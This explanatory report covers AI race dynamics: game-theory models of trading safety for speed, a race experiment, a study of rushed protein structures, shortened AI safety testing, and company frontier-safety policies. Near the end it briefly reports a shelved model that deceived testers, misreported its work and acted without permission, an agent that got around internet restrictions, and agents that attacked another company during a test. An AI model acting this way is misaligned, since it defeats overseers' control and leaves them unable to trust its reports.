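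With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety at 0.4 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it has no reason to. A 20 percent chance of its own safe win, worth 1, is no better for it than a 40 percent chance of the leader's safe win, worth 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 if it is to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though neither team's technology has changed.

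### What funding and rhetoric would do

The same formula gives a rough idea of how a government could affect this race. The changes in capability and enmity in the table are invented for illustration and don't correspond to any real budget or speech.

| Change | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Funding adds 0.1 to the leader's capability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
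| Funding adds 0.1 to the laggard's capability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Funding brings the laggard level | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Hostile rhetoric raises enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

Funding the leader reduces the danger because the leader can trade its extra capability for precautions. Funding the laggard increases the danger until the two are level. After that, further funding gives the former laggard a growing lead, and the danger falls.

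The lagging country's hostility is what matters here, because that country decides whether to gamble. Hostile rhetoric from the leading country is therefore dangerous mainly if it makes the lagging country more hostile.

In theory, when more than two teams compete, only the gap between the top two affects safety. The companies with the best AI models at the end of 2026 are all American, so if this result applied strictly, public support for a Chinese or European developer would make no difference to safety until that developer reached second place. The American companies and their government clearly pay attention to China, so the result can't be applied that strictly, but it is a reason not to worry that a project like Switzerland's Apertus will speed up the race.

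### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the danger when teams know less about each other. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so the gap in capability between two teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

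| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous, which is more surprising. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind, and a team that doesn't know even its own capability has neither reason.

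There are exceptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a lower risk when both know everything (67 percent) than when each knows only its own capability (78 percent). Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and the range is wide, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

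In this model the slightest advantage guarantees victory, so its result is not a good argument for secrecy. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger probability of winning. Information about rivals has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while those who learn that they are close cut more. The first effect is stronger, and openness makes the race safer, unless the race is very hostile and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Luck plays a large part in AI research, so this second model seems the better guide.

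### Cheaper compute and subsidies

In the models so far, a team's capability is fixed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead lets competitors buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A competitor's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so if it has one rival and performs twice as well, it wins two times out of three. Its safety is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a four-in-five chance of avoiding one.

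Whether cheap compute is good for safety depends on three elasticities:

- α is the percentage gain in safety from 1 percent more compute for safety.
- β is the percentage gain in performance from 1 percent more compute for performance.
- θ is the percentage loss of safety from a 1 percent rise in performance.

When the competitors are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

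Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a competitor doubles its compute for both purposes. Its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the factor is 2^(−0.25), a loss of 16 percent. Cheap compute is harmful in this case because the more powerful system is harder to make safe and the extra safety work doesn't make up for it. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises safety by 19 percent, so cheap compute helps.

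Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, so a government can't tell from this theory whether taxing chips or subsidising them would make AI safer. The result also concerns a price that everyone pays, whereas export controls raise the price for only one side.

Subsidising a single competitor can raise or lower safety, depending on the amount. A small subsidy often lowers it, because the competitors put more into performance to beat each other. With a large enough subsidy, the others can no longer compete, and the recipient can be almost perfectly safe and still win. The last result assumes that the prize is fixed. If better AI is valuable in itself, the recipient may keep pushing for performance after its rivals have dropped out.

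Jensen and colleagues also consider unequal competitors. In one example, one competitor is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price of compute for whoever receives it. If performance makes safety moderately harder, the best policy is to subsidise the stronger competitor. If it makes safety much harder, the best policy is to subsidise nobody, though subsidising the stronger competitor is still better than subsidising the weaker one or both. When there is little conflict between performance and safety, subsidising the weaker competitor can be better.

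In this model, government funding for the more careful competitor often backfires. The subsidy puts pressure on the reckless competitor, which responds by cutting back further on safety. If the reckless competitor gets the money instead, it is under less pressure, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Funding the careful competitor is reliably better only if a disaster can come from the winner alone and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

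These results are less certain than mathematical proofs. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of input values and checked that each claim held. They covered the cases they thought most likely, but a claim could still fail for a combination they didn't test.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies how resources affect safety. In the model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed.

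The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of companies is above a critical level. Below that level, each company expects to benefit from achieving AGI, and giving every company more resources brings AGI sooner but makes a disaster less likely once it arrives. Above it, extra resources make a disaster more likely, and the companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains to UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

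Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a government might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also encourage private companies to be more careful. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as an example. But a public project can only affect its competitors' behaviour if they think it might win, and Switzerland's model, Apertus, was too far behind at release for them to think so.

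### The contest and the shared hazard

A company that slows down reduces its chance of winning, and it gets only part of the benefit of making everyone safer. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two effects in the November paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan imagines three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Faster research gives safety knowledge less time to build up. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hope to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize. Reaching the end of the takeoff period earlier improves a company's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

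A company deciding whether to delay another month compares the reduction in danger with the value it loses by waiting. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept another month whenever it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly rate at which they discount future gains.

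A racing company demands much more. With *N* companies, a discount rate of *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of what the industry stands to gain, and odds of winning that improve by about κ for each month of head start, the required reduction is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 points.

The first term is 0.75 instead of 0.25 because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term, 7.5, comes from the contest. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if it brings 33 times as much safety as a common rule would require.

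| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

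The 37-month figure comes from putting the 3.1 percent share into Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing either force slows the companies a lot, because each strengthens the other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept much more danger for the same improvement in its odds.

This also makes it hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the companies already account for all the hazard they create eliminates only the last 39 percent. Gan's average of the two is 65 percent.

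One company's restraint achieves little, because the other two are still racing each other. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its compute while the others carry on as before, two-thirds of the hazard remains, and by Gan's formula the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 61 percent. But the other two also slow down a little, cutting their research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, which brings the chance down to 57 percent. The total reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

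The model's results for public safety research are also discouraging, because companies respond to it by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. The research is still clearly worthwhile, but the extra speed cancels about a quarter of its benefit. Forcing every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent, also leads companies to put more into capability research, which leaves their customers worse off. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 54 percent.

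Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of its own research. Real companies delay publication and keep some findings private. Releasing a model's weights isn't enough, because a company can still keep secret the methods it used to build the model. Gan doesn't consider that foreign competitors could also use whatever the companies published.

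### How much Gan's numbers can support

The inputs to Gan's model are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore can't be evidence that companies will race this fast, but if its assumptions are right, it gives an estimate of how much more slowly they would go under a common rule.

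If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the difference. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest makes Gan's companies choose to put half their compute into research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume such a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but many researchers may think the danger is too low for this version of the model to apply.

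The 69-month figure also depends on the assumptions in Gan's model that safety knowledge builds up with time and that half of the normal progress needs no dedicated compute. If researchers learned nothing about safety while they waited, slowing down would only prolong the danger. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. This growth allows the companies to finish with 0.06 percent of the compute.

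Finally, Gan's players are companies, and the common rule serves their interests. It ignores the harm a delay would do to patients waiting for a new drug, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone who doesn't own an AI company. A single government could probably impose the common rule on its own companies, and Gan uses it to criticise the White House accord of September 2026 for not limiting their speed. But the model has no foreign competitors, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if China didn't follow the rule.

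### When competitors can hold each other back

The companies in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does.

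In one of their examples, a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 as it advances at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival does. Safety improves at half of full speed. If both companies race, each company's profits grow (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 faster than if both pace themselves. If the hazard is below 0.5, both prefer racing. But a company whose rival races anyway would give up 2 × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth by slowing down, so it slows down only if the hazard is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, because each company paces itself if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't.

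In this model, public safety research has a better side effect than in Gan's. If safety improved at 90 percent of full speed and the hazard were constant whenever capability was ahead of safety, the two thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. The companies could then advance safely at almost full speed, so they would gain little by racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a company could race for months before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, with a limit on how high the hazard can go, pacing lasts only if rivals notice racing soon enough. They suggest letting outside evaluators track what companies have built internally. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond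 to what they learn later.

Stopping altogether is harder to arrange than slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries directly. Each country either accelerates or keeps to a slower, safer baseline. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one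 accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of being first.

The gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up with 6 instead of the baseline 7. If the cost is 3, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to.

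If the danger is set at 3, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 1.8/3, or 60 percent. If either the danger were twice as great or the advantage of being first over being second were half as large, the threshold would be 30 percent.

The shared danger doesn't deter a country that is sure its rival will accelerate, since it will suffer the harm either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a more pessimistic version of this argument. Each competitor expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether it accelerates or holds back, so even the prospect of an enormous one doesn't slow the race. This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh, whose companies do slow down when the danger is high enough. The results differ because a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back only if holding back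 avoids some of the danger.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes a rival more likely to race. People who think the race must be won usually expect the winner to gain a lasting military or economic advantage. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the two sides disagree about the size of *A* − *B* and *c*. A model can't settle this disagreement because the modeller has to supply both values.

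Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a more practical argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make cooperation on safety rational for a company:

- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It expects a large benefit if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by taking advantage of the others' restraint.
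- It expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

A government can influence most of these. For example, it can make trust easier by inspecting companies, or it can fine a company that takes advantage of the others. Companies then don't have to be unselfish to cooperate. A company that refuses to slow down alone can still support a rule that binds its competitors too.

Countries have no authority above them to impose fines, so hostility between them matters more. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state won't take that risk unless it catches up with the leader.

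### Whether there is a single prize

In most of these models, one competitor wins and the others get much less. By contrast, at the end of 2026 several companies have similar AI models and plenty of customers. A follower that can copy the leader cheaply may even have an advantage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough second-mover advantage would change their results. If *B* were greater than *A*, neither country would want to accelerate.

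A head start matters less in Gan's contest than in most. A company three months ahead of two equal rivals would have about a 39 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. Even this advantage is enough to produce a dangerous race, in which the companies put 50 percent of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a head start mattered half as much, those figures would fall to 8 percent and 49 percent.

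Competitors' behaviour depends on how valuable they think the prize is. A government that keeps telling companies and other countries that the winner will take everything could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if that is false.

### Whether safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety gained means a unit of capability lost. This is too simple. Training models on people's judgements, for example, made them both safer and more capable. Customers may also refuse to buy unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they often crashed. In their model, θ would then be low or even negative, and a competitor would have little reason to trade safety for performance.

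*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead frontier AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect unlikely catastrophes. It cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Customer pressure does little to prevent these catastrophes, because customers can't judge which company is more likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may even lose customers to a less cautious one. The argument that unsafe products lose customers is therefore convincing for everyday failures, but much less so for the disasters in these models.

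### Danger after the race

Most of the models also stop counting risk too early. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only danger comes when the winner switches on its AI. Gan counts the risk only until AI surpasses human scientists, reasoning that an AI still under control by then could help with safety. But even if development goes without an accident, criminals can misuse the finished AI, and a state could use it to threaten others.

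Jensen and colleagues compare two versions of their model, one in which only the winner can cause a disaster and one in which any competitor can. In the second version, even a very large difference in attitudes to safety doesn't guarantee that funding the more careful competitor is the better choice, because a careful winner can't prevent a disaster that a reckless loser has already caused.

People who think the race must be won also object that a government may have good reason to fear a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something to reduce, for example through shared research or joint projects. But their model also gives the objection some support. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 does not need to cut safety at all. On this view, the safest policy is to get so far ahead that the rival gives up.

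A larger lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it for safety and knows how large it is. If the rival's government responds with enough funding to match every gain in the leader's capability, the lead doesn't grow and the danger stays the same.

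## What experiments and company conduct show about racing and safety

The models explain why a competitor might give up safety for speed, but few researchers have directly tested whether people and companies do.

### A race game for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them at random to play rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending.

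The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race under these rules.

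| Player's choices, and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, rival always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, players face no real dilemma, because two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At the highest risk, playing Unsafe every round is ruinous, but playing it once against a careful rival raises a player's expected points from 59 to 99. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead wins everything, so players had a strong reason to be slightly less careful than their rival whatever the maximum risk.

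Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

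Players with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first players behaved, and recruited a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics.

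### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result is just short of statistical significance.

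The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A title about copying would have fitted the data better. Both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who search a dataset for patterns will usually find some.

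The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex compared players with and without rivals in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019). Players gathered information before guessing an answer, and some could lose the reward to a faster competitor. As the researchers had predicted, players with a competitor guessed on less information and were wrong more often, but they didn't work any harder. This is better evidence that rivalry causes haste, though the game didn't involve AI or danger.

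The AI race game looks a little like a contest between the United States and China because it has two players and nobody to enforce an agreement. It suggests that rivals may copy each other's risks without being hostile to each other or unusually fond of gambling. But it leaves out most of what would matter between states. The players couldn't talk, negotiate or inspect each other's work, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. In the models, states gamble because they fear a rival's victory and share the damage with everyone else, but the experiment varied neither factor. The players were also individuals deciding within two minutes for a £2 prize, not governments.

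Role-playing exercises are closer to real diplomacy but lack experimental control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of a game in which people play the leaders of countries and AI companies. They concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are the impressions of people who ran the game, and the study had no comparison group.

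### Haste in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, the source of AlphaFold's training data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures to test whether competition makes the work worse.

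Hill and Stein counted a structure as contested if separate teams were working on it at the same time. They measured quality with three standard technical scores, such as how much detail the data show. A scientist can't improve these scores by writing a better paper. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure.

Scientists respond to the competition they expect, which no database records. Hill and Stein therefore estimated it by predicting how many citations each structure would attract, using only information available beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had written about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

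The more promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be contested, though only about one in ten of them was. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a structure, but they finished the more promising ones about two and a half months sooner. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

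Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the protein hardly changes the result, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For a better test, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with large government-funded consortia that tried to map as many protein shapes as possible and cared much less about being first. The consortia published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while the other scientists published on more than 80 percent. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the consortia's quality should have fallen just as steeply on promising proteins, but it fell much less. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition made scientists finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

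Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imagined project was. The scientists said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when the project was more competitive. Together with the comparison of the two groups, these answers make a convincing case that competition lowered quality.

Public money mattered here because of the terms attached to it. University laboratories also depend largely on government grants, but their scientists, unlike those in the consortia, need to publish first to advance their careers. A government that wants careful work in a competitive field might therefore do better to fund some scientists who don't have to race than to give more money to those who do. The laboratories were competing with each other for credit, so national rivalry doesn't explain the pattern.

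The finding applies only partly to AI. Like scientists, AI developers can save time by checking less, and outsiders may not notice at first. But AI companies mainly want customers, who come back only if the product works. The companies can also follow their rivals' releases, while biologists often don't know that they have a rival. Later teams repaired most of the poor protein structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A company can also repair a chatbot, but it may not get a second attempt after the kind of disaster in the race models.

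### Shorter tests at AI companies

The best-documented cases of hurried testing involve OpenAI, partly because many of its staff have talked to journalists. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had to fit its work into about a week to meet the launch date, and that some employees thought the process had failed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that a further analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than company rules allowed. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which was within the rules.

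In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. They had months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is partly plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation doesn't help with problems that nobody has thought to test for. METR, one of the outside groups, noted that it had examined OpenAI's o3 model that month over a relatively short period.

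In both cases the pressure appears to have been commercial. The competitors in these accounts are Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American companies, and public money plays no part in either.

A Chinese company did affect OpenAI's schedule at least once. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't say OpenAI would shorten any tests, and nobody has shown that it did. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so the competition came from a foreign company rather than a foreign government's budget. The episode still suggests that a Chinese developer can add to the pressure on American ones, however it is funded.

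Other companies have released models before publishing their safety results. Google published a safety summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in spring 2025, and xAI took more than a month for Grok 4 that summer. This is weaker evidence of haste, because a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up. But outsiders could check the tests only after the public had the model.

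### Rules that depend on rivals

Several companies' safety rules take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards even during development. But when OpenAI announced the framework, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

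OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, and judge that lowering them wouldn't add much to that danger. It must also announce publicly that it is lowering them, and keep them stronger than the other developer's. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written partly to comply with European law, OpenAI said that it would continue to use and revise the older document.

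Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in May 2025. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It would also admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also makes the company's adoption of the rules depend partly on whether others adopt similar ones.

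These clauses allow companies to do what the players did in the race game. They are reasonable up to a point, because one company's restraint achieves little if a customer can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's limits how far it can weaken them. If two companies both followed this rule, they couldn't drive each other to weaker safeguards, because neither could go below the other. A third company without the rule could still lead both to weaken theirs, though not quite to its own level.

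The third company could well be foreign, since the clauses don't mention nationality and the best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by only a few months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards. If one of these Chinese models crossed a danger threshold, an American company could cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards, whether or not the Chinese state had paid for the model.

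The main weakness is that each company decides for itself whether a competitor has made caution pointless. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The people who would gain most from a faster release therefore make the decision.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the strongest evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the model failed the company's alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking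 permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up something by waiting, because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided. The news came a day before the company's yearly conference for software developers, whom it is trying to win from Anthropic, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. The race models assume a similar trade-off, but between testing and speed rather than between two qualities of one product.

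But OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release it. Few businesses want an agent that lies about its work. OpenAI was also already dealing with a series of security incidents. In the worst, hundreds of its internal agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Another embarrassing failure could have hurt OpenAI more than a missed launch. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a product that worked well and carried a small chance of catastrophe.

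OpenAI had been moving towards stricter rules before this. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

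In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI gave no figure, and a company asking for common standards has an interest in stressing how much caution slows it. The visible setback was small, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month, only about a month after the dropped model had been due, and was still close to Anthropic at the frontier. The delay might have hurt OpenAI more if Anthropic hadn't slowed down too.

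Reports on the shelved model name Anthropic, another US company, as the competitor, and they don't mention public funding. OpenAI didn't cite China as a reason either to release the model or to hold it back. The US government may have had some influence as a regulator, since it had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI does say that states are increasingly interested in the most powerful systems for reasons of security and competitiveness, but it doesn't give this as a reason for its own decisions.

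### When a rival raises the standard

Companies that copy a rival's risk-taking might also copy its precautions. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea.

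OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

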